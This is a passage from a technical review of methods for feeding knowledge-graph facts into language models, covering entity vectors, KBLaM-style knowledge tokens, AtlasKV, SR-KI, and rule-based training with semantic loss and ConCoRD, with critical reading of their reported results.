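| Company ownership (13,008) | 64.8 → 71.3 (+6.5) | 38.0 → 48.8 (+10.8) | 76.6 → 90.1 (+13.5) |

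The vectors helped in all twelve cases, which is encouraging, but the 38.4-point gain is a poor guide to their value. After fine-tuning on more than 100,000 YAGO questions, the Mistral baseline scored 0.0%, while TinyLlama, a model about a seventh of its size, reached 25.3%. Mistral's training probably went wrong. Nishat and colleagues used the same learning rate for every model, and a rate that works for one model can fail for another. Even with the vectors, Mistral scored lower on YAGO than TinyLlama did without them, and lower on Wikidata than Vicuna did without them. Excluding Mistral, the median gain across the remaining eight comparisons is about 5 points.

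The Wikidata test is also small. Vicuna's gain of 0.7 points is about four of the 633 questions, and the standard error of a single score is about 1.9 points. Nishat and colleagues report that 22 of their 24 significance tests were positive, but each test seems to compare four variants of one text-overlap measure, such as BLEU-1 to BLEU-4, instead of comparing answers question by question. For Vicuna on company ownership, the four BLEU differences alone reproduce the published test statistic of 2.047. Agreement among such related measures doesn't show that the gain would recur on new questions.

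The company results are firmer, and more relevant to specialised fields. With 13,008 questions, chance can't explain a gain of 6.5 points or more. But TinyLlama's 13.5-point gain depends partly on the choice of projection. The complex version, which Nishat and colleagues used everywhere else, reached 84.8%, a gain of 8.2 points. They used the linear version here because it scored best, and suggest that it suits the company graph because that graph is sparser. Halving the length of the vectors to 512 numbers lowered the score by only 0.6 points.

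Their analysis of 200 of TinyLlama's mistakes with and without the vectors gives a better idea of what improved. The fine-tuned baseline had a habit of answering with the names it had seen most often. One company, Orsini SpA, appeared in 37.5% of its wrong answers, and in 15% of those from the version with vectors. Combining the shares of each kind of mistake with the overall error rates gives a rough estimate:

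| Share of all answers | Without vectors | With vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Completely wrong name | about 16% | about 5% |
| Wrong "true" or "false" | about 7% | about 4% |

The vectors cut unrelated names by more than two-thirds, but helped much less with questions such as whether one named company controls another. A likely reason is that these questions involve two companies and the model gets the vector for only one.

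### What the vector leaves out

In the two-dimensional example, ALIGNed-LLM would give the language model the head (1, 2), but not the relation (3, −1) or the tail (4, 1). It doesn't add the head and relation vectors as TransE does. The model has to work out the relation from the wording of the question and then produce the right name without a table of vectors to look it up in. This procedure doesn't apply the control rule or stop the model from writing a name that isn't in the graph.

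The vectors are only a rough guide to the facts. A common test ranks all entities as possible tails of a triple and averages 1/rank for the correct entity, so a score of 1 means the correct entity always comes first. TransE scored 0.570 on the company graph, 0.515 on YAGO and 0.253 on Wikidata. An embedding that always ranked the correct entity fourth would score 0.25. Researchers usually run this test on triples held back from training, so it measures how well an embedding predicts missing facts more than how well it stores known ones.

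The test questions were also easier than real ones, since templates supplied the wording for YAGO and the company graph. For example, "Where was {x} born?" covers every birthplace in YAGO, and a small set of templates covers each of the seven relations in the company graph. Mintaka's questions are more varied and include counting, comparisons and questions that need several facts. Two of the three models gained less than 2 points on it.

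More importantly, the program gives the model the right entity. Someone has already distinguished BetaCorp from Beta Corp Spa before the model receives the vector, although Nishat and colleagues present the system as a way to make that distinction. In a working system, another program would have to match the name in the question to an entry in the graph. If it picked the wrong company, the model would receive that company's vector.

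The comparison with the fine-tuned baselines is also slightly uneven. Nishat and colleagues say that both versions have the same knowledge, but they trained TransE on the reference graph and the baselines on question-and-answer pairs. If the graph contained the triples behind the test questions, the vectors could carry information that was missing from the baselines' training data. That would be a real advantage of the method, since its purpose is to supply facts, but writing those triples into the prompt would supply them too. The version with vectors also had 50 or 100 passes of projection training, and the baseline had no equivalent.

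### Would random vectors do as well?

Such a vector could help in at least two ways. It could carry facts about the entity, or it could serve only as a unique label, which would help a model that mixes up similar names. Replacing the graph's vectors with random ones would distinguish these explanations, because random vectors contain no facts but still work well as labels, since any two with 1,024 numbers are almost always nearly orthogonal. Nishat and colleagues didn't try this, but others have with similar systems.

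Fu and colleagues tested ERNIE and four other systems of its generation. They kept each system as it was, but during fine-tuning and testing they replaced the matching piece of knowledge with a random one from the same source. They ran each experiment five times. The scores are F1, which combines how many of the system's answers are right with how many of the right answers it finds:

| System and task | Matching knowledge | Random knowledge |
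|---|---|---|
| ERNIE, classifying entities | 75.33 | 75.37 |
| ERNIE, identifying relations | 63.79 | 63.73 |
| LUKE, answering questions about a passage | 92.34 | 92.39 |

The differences are far smaller than the variation between runs. With pure random noise, ERNIE scored 75.07 on the first task, still above the 73.56 that BERT scored without added knowledge. Fu and colleagues think that the added knowledge acts as noise, and that noise makes training more robust. But ERNIE had also learned from the graph in its first stage of training, which this experiment left unchanged, so that stage may explain part of its lead over BERT. The tasks mostly involve labelling text that already contains much of the information the model needs, unlike a question about who owns a private company.

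The content of the added knowledge did matter in one of their follow-up experiments. They replaced detailed facts with a short note on what kind of thing each entity is, such as that Grumpy Cat is a cat and a cat is an animal, and added it to the sentence as text. On FewRel, a test of identifying relations, BERT alone scored 84.89. Adding correct notes raised the score to 87.34, while adding random ones lowered it to 83.43.

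KnowLA provides a test on a larger and more recent model. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *KnowLA*, add a layer to Llama 2-7B, a model from Meta. For each important word in the input, a program finds up to five entities with a matching name. The layer converts their TransE vectors to the right length, weights them by how similar they are to the word's current vector, and adds the mixture to it. It also has a "sentinel" vector, which stands for no entity and can take most of the weight when none of them fits. Luo and colleagues trained this layer and a set of LoRA matrices on 52,000 general instructions, not on questions made from the graph. They then compared vectors from several graphs with random ones (accuracy in %):

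| Test | LoRA only | Random | ConceptNet | Wikidata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 56.92 | 57.49 | 58.39 | 57.90 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 52.61 | 52.61 | 53.22 | 53.21 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 28.93 | 29.26 | 30.19 | 29.39 |
| WebQuestionSP (facts) | 67.55 | 67.68 | 68.12 | 67.49 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 68.70 | 69.34 | 69.40 | 68.92 |

ConceptNet, a graph of everyday concepts, did best on every test, and both graphs beat random vectors on the three reasoning tests. On the two factual tests, however, random vectors beat those from Wikidata, the graph that stores facts about particular people and places. ConceptNet's lead over random vectors was 0.06 points on TriviaQA, or about 4 of 7,500 questions, and 11 of 1,221 questions on CommonsenseQA. All of these differences could easily be due to chance. The results were more favourable on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions,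 where all the graphs beat random vectors, though answers were scored by how closely their wording matched a reference answer.

Luo and colleagues believe that the vectors activate knowledge the model already has. When asked what the Snark turns into in Lewis Carroll's poem, the model with ConceptNet vectors correctly answered "Boojum", although ConceptNet has no entry for it. The explanation may well be right, but KnowLA would then only help the model recall facts it had already learned.

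They also found that a more expressive embedding does not always work better inside a language model. When they used ConceptNet vectors from RotatE instead of TransE, accuracy fell from 58.39% to 57.58% on CommonsenseQA and from 30.19% to 27.31% on BIG-Bench Hard. They suspect that RotatE's complex-valued vectors are harder to convert into the language model's own vectors.

A shuffled graph would be a stricter control than random vectors. *The Mechanism Matters* (2026), a paper on agents that learn by trial and error, describes how to make one by repeatedly picking two triples and swapping their tails. Every entity keeps the same number of incoming and outgoing links, but the links now connect entities at random. Training TransE on a shuffled company graph would produce vectors with many of the same statistical properties as the real ones but almost none of the true facts. If ALIGNed-LLM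 kept its gains with those vectors, the facts in the graph could not be the cause.

### Encoding the facts around an entity

Newer systems give the language model more than a single entity's vector. According to Nishat and colleagues, KG-Adapter (2024) encodes relations and whole triples as well as entities, and trains only a small number of added parameters. It uses a graph neural network, which repeatedly updates each entity's vector by mixing in its neighbours' vectors.

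*KoRe* (Cavicchini, Giunchiglia and Staiano, 2026) uses a text model and a graph neural network instead of TransE. A program collects the triples that directly involve the entity in the question, and the text model turns their labels into vectors. The graph neural network condenses these into one vector, which a further step replaces with 20 entries from a learned codebook of 128. A projection layer converts the 20 entries into token vectors for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Because the starting vectors come from labels, the system can encode an entity it has never seen, whereas TransE would first have to learn a vector for it.

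This allows a test that partly makes up for the lack of a random-vector control. In the Tri-REx data set, the entities in the test questions don't occur in training, so a mere label can't help the model answer. Cavicchini and colleagues measured how often the correct answer's tokens ranked first, or among the top ten, in the model's predictions:

| Tri-REx | First | Top ten | Average input tokens |
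|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B alone | 3.8% | 22.3% | 36 |
| LoRA training without the graph | 0.0% | 0.2% | 36 |
| KoRe | 28.1% | 63.5% | 70 |
| Triples written out as text | 33.9% | 75.9% | 252 |

The LoRA-only baseline is suspiciously bad, since training made it far worse than the original model. But KoRe also beat the original model by a wide margin, which would be hard to explain if its vectors carried no facts. This is better evidence than the ALIGNed-LLM results that graph content reaches the language model. The same facts worked better as plain text on this test, so the compression does lose something.

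On two other question sets, a version of KoRe trained further on one of them ranked the correct answer first far more often than the text prompt did. On SimpleQuestions, the rates were 51.5% for KoRe and 6.2% for the text prompt. Cavicchini and colleagues note that the text prompt may have scored lower because its responses opened with a conversational phrase. Its top-ten score on SimpleQuestions was 82.5%, compared with 77.8% for KoRe. KoRe also uses only an entity's direct links, so it was not built for questions that require following several links, such as the one about MyBank's ultimate controller. Cavicchini and colleagues add that it is hard to trace which triples influenced an answer.

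*The Graph Language* (Pirrò, 2026) presents GRALAN, a system for such longer chains. A program first extracts the part of the graph most relevant to the question, following up to about three links. A graph neural network encodes this extract, and a frozen language model, Google's FLAN-T5-XXL, receives one vector for the whole extract and one for each of the five most relevant entities. A classifier then uses the model's last hidden vector to pick an entity from the extract as the answer. Because the language model doesn't write the answer itself, the system can choose the wrong entity but can't invent one.

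GRALAN correctly answered 86.6% of the hardest three-link questions in the PathQuestion tests, against 83.3% for the best earlier system in Pirrò's comparison. It also scored 100% on MetaQA's two- and three-link questions about films, but TransferNet, an older system without a large language model, did too. The perfect score is therefore little evidence of the value of combining graph vectors with a language model. Pirrò varied the size of the extract, the language model and the way of choosing the answer, but didn't replace the graph's vectors with random or shuffled ones.

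*Overcoming the Impedance Mismatch* (2026) proposes to keep the relations explicit. It "binds" each relation to its entity with an operation that combines their two vectors into one of the same length, then adds up the bound pairs. The sum could represent that BetaCorp is the controller and AlphaCorp the controlled company, which a single entity vector doesn't make explicit. The paper proposes injecting this sum into the model's middle attention layers. According to the paper, this would force the model to respect the relations, but the model could still give the injected vector little weight.

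## How are whole triples stored in the model's attention layers?

Given only an entity vector, the model must infer the relation and the answer. KBLaM, a Microsoft Research system presented at ICLR 2025, supplies both by turning each triple into a knowledge token.

### From a triple to a knowledge token

Take the triple (AlphaCorp, controller, BetaCorp). KBLaM processes it in four steps:

1. A program writes two strings, "The controller of AlphaCorp" for the key and "BetaCorp" for the value.
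2. A sentence encoder, a ready-made network that turns text into vectors, converts each string into 1,536 numbers.
3. Linear adapters, which are learned matrices, convert both vectors to the length that the language model uses. Each attention layer has its own adapters. The resulting key and value form the knowledge token.
4. When a question comes in, each of its tokens compares a query with the keys of all the knowledge tokens, as well as with the keys of the question's earlier tokens.

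The output of the attention step at one position is

```
[ sum of exp(g)·V over triples + sum of exp(w)·v over text tokens ]
/ [ sum of exp(g) over triples + sum of exp(w) over text tokens ]
```

V is a triple's value vector, and v is a text token's. The scores g and w measure how well the query matches each key. Both are inner products divided by √D, where D is the dimension of the vectors. KBLaM learns a separate query matrix for g, which starts as a copy of the model's own query matrix.

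Knowledge tokens have no queries, so they don't attend to one another or to the question. The order of the triples therefore makes no difference, and changing a fact means replacing one knowledge token. Without any triples, the formula becomes ordinary attention, and because training doesn't change the original weights, the model behaves exactly as it did before training.

This design also keeps the cost down. With M triples and a question of N tokens, each layer makes (M + N) × N comparisons, which form a rectangle instead of the usual square (hence the name "rectangular attention"). Microsoft's *Introducing KBLaM* equates 10,000 triples with about 200,000 tokens of text. For a question of 20 tokens, the two approaches compare as follows:

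- knowledge tokens: (10,000 + 20) × 20 ≈ 200,000 comparisons
- triples as text in the prompt: (200,000 + 20)² ≈ 40 billion, or half that with the mask that hides later tokens

Doubling the number of triples roughly doubles the first figure and quadruples the second. A program can store the processed text and reuse it, but must process it again when a fact changes.

### Keeping the graph from drowning out the question

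A large graph creates another problem. If all the scores are about equal, 10,000 triples leave the 20 tokens of the question with only 0.2% of the attention. KBLaM therefore adds log C − log M to every triple's score when it answers questions. C is 100, the largest number of triples it saw in training. Since

exp(log C − log M) = C/M = 100/10,000 = 0.01

the correction multiplies each triple's term in the formula by 0.01. Together, the 10,000 triples then carry as much weight as 100 would, and the question's share rises to 20/120, or about 17%.

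The correction protects the question, but it doesn't help the right triple stand out from the others. Suppose the right triple scores 7 and everything else scores 0. The attention then divides like this:

| | Right triple | Other triples | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 triples | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| 10,000 triples, uncorrected | 10% | 90% | 0.2% |
| 10,000 triples, corrected | 8% | 76% | 15% |

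Getting back to 90% would require raising the right triple's score from 7 to about 11.6. The adapters have to separate the right key from the wrong ones much more sharply in a large graph than in the small graphs they trained on.

### What KBLaM's tests found

The adapters don't need to train on the graph they will later be used with. For *KBLaM*, a GPT model invented 45,000 names and gave each a description, objectives and a purpose, which made about 135,000 triples. It was told to make these details unrelated to the names. "Posh Poodle", for example, is a line of organic teas, which a model can't know without reading the triple. The adapters were trained with Meta's Llama 3 8B on questions about random sets of 10 to 100 triples, which took one or two days on a single GPU.

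The tests used 15,000 invented triples held back from training and a second graph built from emails at the energy company Enron. On the invented triples, KBLaM's answers were about as good as those of the same model with the triples written into its prompt, and they got only slightly worse with 10,000 triples. The version with triples in the prompt ran out of memory above 200 triples. KBLaM did worse on the Enron graph, but still better than the model without any added facts.

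The paper also reports that, for the invented triples, the right triple usually received the most attention in layer 15 of the model's 32 layers. BM25, a standard keyword search, was slightly better at ranking the right triple first, but KBLaM beat it when the question used a slightly different name, such as "Euler's Building" instead of "Euler's Edifice".

The paper shows these results only as charts, but Huang, Tsang and colleagues (2025) retrained KBLaM with a smaller sentence encoder and reported numbers for Enron in *AtlasKV*. The right triple ranked first for 90% of questions with 10 triples in the graph, 50.9% with 100, 25.5% with 1,000 and 7.3% with 10,000. The smaller encoder may explain part of this drop, since KBLaM reached 20.7% with 10,000 triples when it had a larger encoder and a shorter training run.

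KBLaM also learns to reply that it can't find the information. In a test with 80 answerable and 20 unanswerable questions, it refused about the same share of the unanswerable ones as the graph grew, so it did not make up more answers. But it also wrongly refused more of the answerable ones. Wrong refusals increased even faster for the model with the triples in its prompt. Microsoft says KBLaM has an advantage on graphs of more than about 200 triples, but the text version ran out of memory at roughly that size, so the comparison covers a narrow range.

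The paper's example of an unanswerable question is about "Pesto Paladin", a name missing from the graph. A missing fact about a known entity, such as who controls BetaCorp, would probably be harder to recognise, because BetaCorp's other triples partly match the question.

### AtlasKV: more varied training and fewer comparisons

KBLaM's training questions covered only three properties. Huang and colleagues suspected that this was why it did badly on unfamiliar graphs, so they made AtlasKV's training questions from a real graph. Their program hides the head or tail of a triple, and a language model turns the relation into a noun. If the relation is "produces", the key can be "the product of" the head, with the tail as the value, or "the producer of" the tail, with the head as the value. Adding an opening such as "What is" turns the key into a question. The resulting data has about eight different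 properties for every hundred triples.

They trained AtlasKV on 20,000 triples from a graph of Wikipedia, and tested it on Enron and on two graphs built from academic papers and web pages. The table shows how often the right triple received the most attention:

| Test graph | KBLaM | AtlasKV | AtlasKV without pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron, 100 triples | 50.9% | 67.3% | 76.4% |
| Enron, 10,000 triples | 7.3% | 21.8% | 27.3% |
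| Academic papers, 100 triples | 25.5% | 87.3% | 92.7% |
| Academic papers, 10,000 triples | 0.0% | 16.4% | 47.3% |
| Web pages, 100 triples | 23.6% | 89.1% | 96.4% |
| Web pages, 10,000 triples | 3.6% | 40.0% | 61.8% |

Without pruning, AtlasKV's attention is mathematically equivalent to KBLaM's, so most of the gain in the last column must come from the training data. The gains on academic papers and web pages overstate AtlasKV's advantage, because the program that generated its training questions also generated these tests. The gains are smaller on Enron, which is a fairer test. The tests are also small. All the percentages are consistent with a set of 55 questions, in which case KBLaM answered 4 correctly on Enron (7.3%) and AtlasKV answered 12 (21.8%). With the larger sentence encoder and pruning, AtlasKV scored 19.0% on Enron at 10,000 triples, slightly below KBLaM.

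Pruning makes much larger graphs possible. A program first groups similar keys into clusters, and then groups the clusters, which gives three levels. Each group has about as many members as the cube root of the number of triples. For a billion triples, that is 1,000 groups at the top, a million below them and a billion keys at the bottom. At each attention layer that uses the graph, the search then runs as follows:

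1. Score the 1,000 top keys and keep the best 128.
2. Score the 128,000 keys under those and keep the best 64.
3. Score the 64,000 keys under those and keep the best 16, whose values enter the attention formula.

This takes 193,000 comparisons per query instead of a billion. In general the number is 193 times the cube root of M, so a graph with a thousand times as many triples needs only ten times as many comparisons.

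Huang and colleagues report that AtlasKV needs less than 20 GB of GPU memory for a billion triples, while KBLaM needs over 40 GB for 100,000. The rest of AtlasKV's data has to be kept in ordinary memory or on disk. Even with the smaller encoder, a key and a value have 384 numbers each, so a billion pairs take up about 1.5 terabytes at two bytes per number. Moving keys to and from the GPU also takes time. With 10,000 triples, AtlasKV took 6.2 seconds per answer with pruning and 2.1 seconds without it.

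The billion-triple result concerns only memory use. The accuracy tests stop at 100,000 triples, and most stop at 10,000. The first step keeps the best 128 top-level groups, but a graph of 10,000 triples has only about 22, so none are discarded. Those tests therefore don't show how often this step would discard the right answer in a graph of a billion triples.

Huang and colleagues present AtlasKV as an alternative to retrieval, but they compared only its resource use, not its accuracy, with that of retrieval systems. Their text baseline, which put every triple into the prompt, scored above 0.9 out of 1 for answer quality on graphs small enough to fit. On questions that only the larger of two graphs could answer, AtlasKV scored about 0.5 with 10,000 triples.

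### SR-KI: training the attention directly

KBLaM and AtlasKV reward the model only for the right answer, and leave it to learn where to look. Yu, Huang and Liu (2025), in *SR-KI*, also reward it for looking at the right triple. They first trained adapters much like KBLaM's for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. Then they supplied the correct triples to one layer at a time, with wrong triples in all the others, and found that the model answered best when layer 25 had the correct ones. They added a second term to the training loss at that layer:

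attention loss = −log [ exp(a/T) / sum of exp(a′/T) ]

Here a is the average attention score of the correct triple, and a′ runs over that triple and the wrong ones with the highest scores. T is 0.05, a small value that magnifies the differences between scores, so the loss stays high until the correct triple scores clearly higher than the wrong ones. In use, the model selects the top 100 entries at layer 25 and uses only those in all later layers.

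Each fact also has a second entry that links it to a random letter, and the model must give the letter along with its answer as a kind of citation. The data came from Wikidata, in Chinese. In the table, "letter" is how often the model gave the right letter, and "found" is how often the entries it needed came first in a ranking by attention or by a search program:

| Entries | KBLaM, letter | SR-KI, letter | SR-KI, found | Vector search, found | BM25, found |
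|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 97.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% | 97.6% | 76.9% |
| 1,000 | 78.2% | 94.7% | 94.2% | 93.0% | 68.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.9% | 78.0% | 87.0% | 84.2% | 49.9% |
| 40,000 | out of memory | 69.4% | 80.3% | 71.1% | 36.3% |

The vector search used the same sentence encoder as SR-KI and needed no training on the task. Its results stayed close to SR-KI's up to 10,000 entries, so most of SR-KI's advantage over vector search appears in the largest graph.

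KBLaM's collapse at 10,000 entries looks suspicious. It chose the right letter on only 1.6% of single-fact questions, while guessing among 26 letters would succeed about 4% of the time, so the model had apparently stopped giving sensible answers. Yu and colleagues' formula for KBLaM omits the length correction. If their experiment omitted it too, the triples would have drawn most of the model's attention away from the question, and the comparison would be unfair to KBLaM.

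Their results also suggest that high attention scores are a clue to which facts the model relied on, but not a reliable record, which casts doubt on a supposed advantage of these systems. With 100 entries, KBLaM gave the right letter 97.3% of the time, but the needed entries came first in its attention at layer 25 only 22% of the time. With 40,000 entries, a variant of SR-KI that smooths the scores before picking entries gave the right letter more often than the original (74.6% of the time), yet the needed entries came first only 16% of the time.

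SR-KI was worse than KBLaM at refusing unanswerable questions, and both got worse as the graph grew. This contradicts *KBLaM*, which reported that refusals stayed steady. A likely cause for SR-KI is that it always passes on 100 entries, even if none is relevant.

### Lost names and numbers

A knowledge token has the same size whether its value is one word or a long sentence. *KBLaM* acknowledges that this can lose the exact wording, which is a problem for names and numbers. Some of the model's Enron answers show this loss, as they are fluent and on the right subject but false. The graph recorded that the oil company Unocal wanted to secure funds from OPIC, a US government agency, for offshore projects. KBLaM answered that Unocal wanted to secure offshore oil and gas reserves. The graph also recorded that the advertising agency TBWA/Chiat/Day wanted to get rid of private offices and cubicles,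 but KBLaM answered that it wanted to get rid of conference rooms.

SR-KI's results suggest that the loss occurs even when the model finds the right triple. With 100 entries, it did so 98.4% of the time, but its answers scored 0.855 for similarity to the correct names, where 1 is a perfect match. The same model scored 0.985 when given the triples as text. More accurate attention can't restore details that the model can't read out of the value vector.

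This matters a lot for ownership data, where a small error in a stake can move a company across the 50% threshold. KBLaM could also confuse similar names, because it builds its keys from the wording of names, whereas TransE uses the surrounding triples. The tolerance that lets KBLaM match "Euler's Building" to "Euler's Edifice" could also lead it to match BetaCorp to Beta Corp Spa.

Relations with several answers are also difficult to store. All four of MyBank's shareholders would have the key "The shareholder of MyBank". Identical keys get identical scores, so the attention step would return an equal blend of the four values, and the model would have to recover four names and four percentages from it. Putting the whole list into one value would avoid the blend but pack even more information into a single vector.

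### Can the model combine several triples?

The main tests of these three systems don't require it. *KBLaM* and *SR-KI* both include questions about two entities, but these ask for two separate facts, such as the purpose of one thing and the description of another, which the model can look up independently. To find MyBank's ultimate controller, the model would have to look up the shareholders, use their names to look up who controls them, and add up the stakes.

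Rectangular attention doesn't rule out reasoning over chains of facts. A name found in one layer could shape the query in a later layer, or the model could output an intermediate result and use it in the next lookup. But the triples don't include a rule for combining them, so the model would have to have learned the control rule already or get it from the prompt. *KBLaM* leaves training on chains of facts to future work, as do Yu and colleagues. Huang and colleagues concede that treating each triple as an independent fact will "block" such reasoning, although fresh lookups at each step partly make up for it.

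The closest thing to a test comes from Zyurikov and Khodorchenko, in *From Documents to KBLaM*, who turned real documents into triples for a small Microsoft model, Phi-3-mini. A language model judged the answers to 50 questions from each of three sets, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Questions | Without KBLaM | With KBLaM | Accuracy of the triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ObliQA (financial regulations) | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
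| MultiRC (facts from several sentences) | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| DROP (counting and arithmetic) | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.38 |

KBLaM helped far less where the model had to combine facts or calculate. On DROP, this was largely because the program extracted most of the triples incorrectly. MultiRC's triples were better, but the gain was still only 0.05, which could be chance with 50 questions. Zyurikov and Khodorchenko conclude that KBLaM makes facts easier to access but doesn't solve the problem of reasoning with them.

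Another option is to find the chain before the model starts. *Knowledge Capsules* (Ju, Weng and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph search that follows several links from the entity in the question and picks the relevant triples. The frozen language model has already turned each triple into keys and values by processing it as a short sentence, so the system needs no adapters. The original sentences also go into the prompt, which preserves exact names and numbers. Ju and colleagues report better results than retrieval alone on questions that need several facts, but the search outside the model finds the chain.

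Even with the right chain for MyBank, the model would still have to apply the control rule. A program could apply the rule in advance and store the result as one more triple, (MyBank, ultimate controller, BetaCorp), which reduces the question to a single lookup. The program would have to repeat the calculation whenever a stake changed.

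## How are logical rules taught to a language model?

Developers can train the model to follow the control rule itself instead of storing the rule's results as extra triples. A model that answers "yes" to "Does BetaCorp control AlphaCorp?" and "Does AlphaCorp control MyBank?" should then answer "yes" to "Does BetaCorp control MyBank?"

### A penalty for breaking a rule

The usual tool is the semantic loss, which Jingyi Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018. It is a training penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that a rule holds, given the probabilities the model assigns to individual facts. In *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024), Calanzone, Teso and Vergari applied it to a language model. They obtained the probability of a fact by asking the model a question such as "Is a daffodil a flower?" and taking the probability that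 the next token is "yes".

Suppose the rule is "if X is a bird, X is an animal". For an albatross, the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 on the bird question and 0.6 on the animal question. If the two answers are independent, the four possible combinations have these probabilities:

| Bird? | Animal? | Probability | Does the rule allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | Yes |
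| Yes | No | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | No |
| No | Yes | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | Yes |
| No | No | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 | Yes |

The rule therefore holds with a probability of 1 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.64, and the loss is −ln 0.64, or about 0.45.

Training can reduce this loss as intended, by raising the belief that the albatross is an animal, but it can also do so by lowering the belief that the albatross is a bird. If that belief drops to 0.1, the rule holds with a probability of 1 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.96 and the loss falls to about 0.04. The loss has then fallen without making any belief more accurate, and the model now assigns a low probability to the true statement that an albatross is a bird.

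The starting beliefs determine which of these effects is stronger. If a is the belief in "bird" and b the belief in "animal", the loss is −ln(1 − a(1 − b)). Its gradient pushes a down harder than it pushes b up whenever a + b is less than 1. In the example the sum is 1.5, so training mostly raises the belief in "animal", as intended. For an obscure species with beliefs of 0.4 and 0.3, training would mostly lower the belief that the species is a bird. The shortcut is therefore strongest where the model knows least, which is where a specialised graph should help.

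### Consistency and truth

A model is consistent if its answers obey the rules, and factual if its answers are true. A model that answered "no" to every question would obey every rule of the form "if X is an A, then X is a B" while denying every fact it was asked about. When a model's answers break a rule, at least one of them is wrong, but the rule doesn't show which. For example, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, found that Llama 2-70B answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not one.

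According to the 2024 paper, semantic loss alone can make a model less factual, but adding known facts to the rules remedies this. The condition becomes "an albatross is a bird, and if it is a bird, it is an animal", which allows only the first row of the table. The loss is now −ln 0.54, or 0.62. Lowering the belief in "bird" to 0.1 would raise it to 2.81, so this shortcut no longer reduces the loss.

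With this anchor, however, the loss is something familiar:

−ln(0.9 × 0.6) = −ln 0.9 − ln 0.6

This is the ordinary training loss for answering "yes" to both questions. A program could apply the rule to the known facts, derive that an albatross is an animal, and fine-tune the model on both statements. Semantic loss adds something new when the rule and the known facts leave more than one possibility open. For example, a graph might show that exactly one of two companies controls a bank, but not which one.

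Multiplying the beliefs also has a side effect. If a fossil could be either a bird or a stone, a model could assign a belief of 0.5 to both "bird" and "animal" while giving a probability of 1 to the rule that if it is a bird, it is an animal. The formula gives that rule a probability of only 0.75. The loss reaches zero only if the belief in "bird" falls to 0 or the belief in "animal" rises to 1, so training rewards certainty even where doubt is appropriate. Calanzone and colleagues acknowledge that assuming independence can bias what the model learns.

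### Correcting answers with a solver

Rules can also be applied without any training. Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, present a system called ConCoRD, which corrects a whole batch of answers at once:

1. The language model proposes one or more answers to each question, with probabilities.
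2. A second model, trained to compare sentences, estimates whether each pair of answers agree, contradict each other or have no logical connection.
3. A solver picks the combination with the highest score. Each chosen answer multiplies the score by p/(1 − p), where p is its probability. Each broken relation multiplies it by 1 − q, where q is the second model's confidence in that relation.

In one of their examples, a model's most probable answer is "Tbilisi" for the capitals of both Georgia and Afghanistan. Suppose it gives Tbilisi a probability of 0.9 for Georgia and 0.6 for Afghanistan, with 0.4 for Kabul, and the second model gives a 95% probability that one city can't be both capitals. Each pair of answers is scored by multiplying their odds, and the score is multiplied by 0.05 if both answers are Tbilisi. Choosing Tbilisi twice scores 9 × 1.5 × 0.05 ≈ 0.7, while Tbilisi and Kabul score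 9 × 0.67 ≈ 6, so the solver changes the answer for Afghanistan to Kabul.

Mitchell and colleagues tested ConCoRD on BeliefBank, a set of 12,636 true and false statements about 85 animals and plants. The language model was Macaw-Large, a question-answering model with 770 million parameters. They also ran the solver with BeliefBank's own rules, which people had collected by hand, in place of the estimated relations:

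| | F1 | Rules obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Macaw-Large alone | 0.831 | 83.5% |
| With estimated relations | 0.914 | 92.0% |
| With BeliefBank's rules | 0.862 | 93.4% |

The official rules made the answers slightly more consistent but clearly less accurate than the estimated relations did. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the estimates, once the uncertain ones are filtered out, may work better than strictly following the official rules. The solver can also take a similar shortcut. If a model correctly believes that something is a bird but wrongly denies a few of the consequences, the solver may reject "bird" because that restores consistency with the smallest penalty. ConCoRD reduces this problem by giving extra credit when a belief and its consequence are both true.

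ConCoRD can accept facts as statements that its solver must treat as true. Mitchell and colleagues tried this with questions that people had typed into Google, adding a sentence with information about the answer. For the largest of three models, overlap with the correct answers rose only from 0.332 to 0.351. Always choosing the best of the model's four proposed answers would have given 0.423, so the solver could not have corrected most of the errors.

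### Training on rules and facts together

Calanzone and colleagues call their models LoCo-LMs, for "logically consistent language models". To train Macaw-Large, they used a separate part of BeliefBank with 1,072 statements about seven entities, including an albatross, a computer and a daffodil. About 90% of the statements are false. A program applied 2,224 general rules to these entities to produce 14,005 specific ones. They trained the model on the 796 statements that can serve as the "if" part of a rule, and it had to infer the other 276, which occur only as a "then" part.

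The test used the same 85 entities as ConCoRD's, none of which had occurred in training. In the table, "mixed" training sets are random samples of all 1,072 statements:

| Training | F1, "then" statements | F1, all | Rules obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.81 | 83% |
| None, answers corrected by ConCoRD | – | 0.91 | 91% |
| Ordinary, 796 "if" statements | 0.01 | 0.03 | 72% |
| Semantic loss, 796 "if" statements | 0.98 | 0.96 | 99% |
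| Ordinary, 5% mixed | 0.78 | 0.72 | 82% |
| Semantic loss, 5% mixed | 0.83 | 0.81 | 92% |
| Ordinary, 10% mixed | 0.97 | 0.91 | 90% |
| Semantic loss, 10% mixed | 0.97 | 0.89 | 93% |
| Ordinary, 75% mixed | 0.99 | 0.97 | 98% |
| Semantic loss, 75% mixed | 0.99 | 0.95 | 98% |

Semantic loss with the 796 statements beat ConCoRD on both measures. It was also faster to use, taking 2,405 seconds for the whole set compared with ConCoRD's 3,669, because it needs no second model or solver. But the LoCo-LM was trained on BeliefBank's facts and rules, while ConCoRD used the facts only to adjust two settings and did not use the rules.

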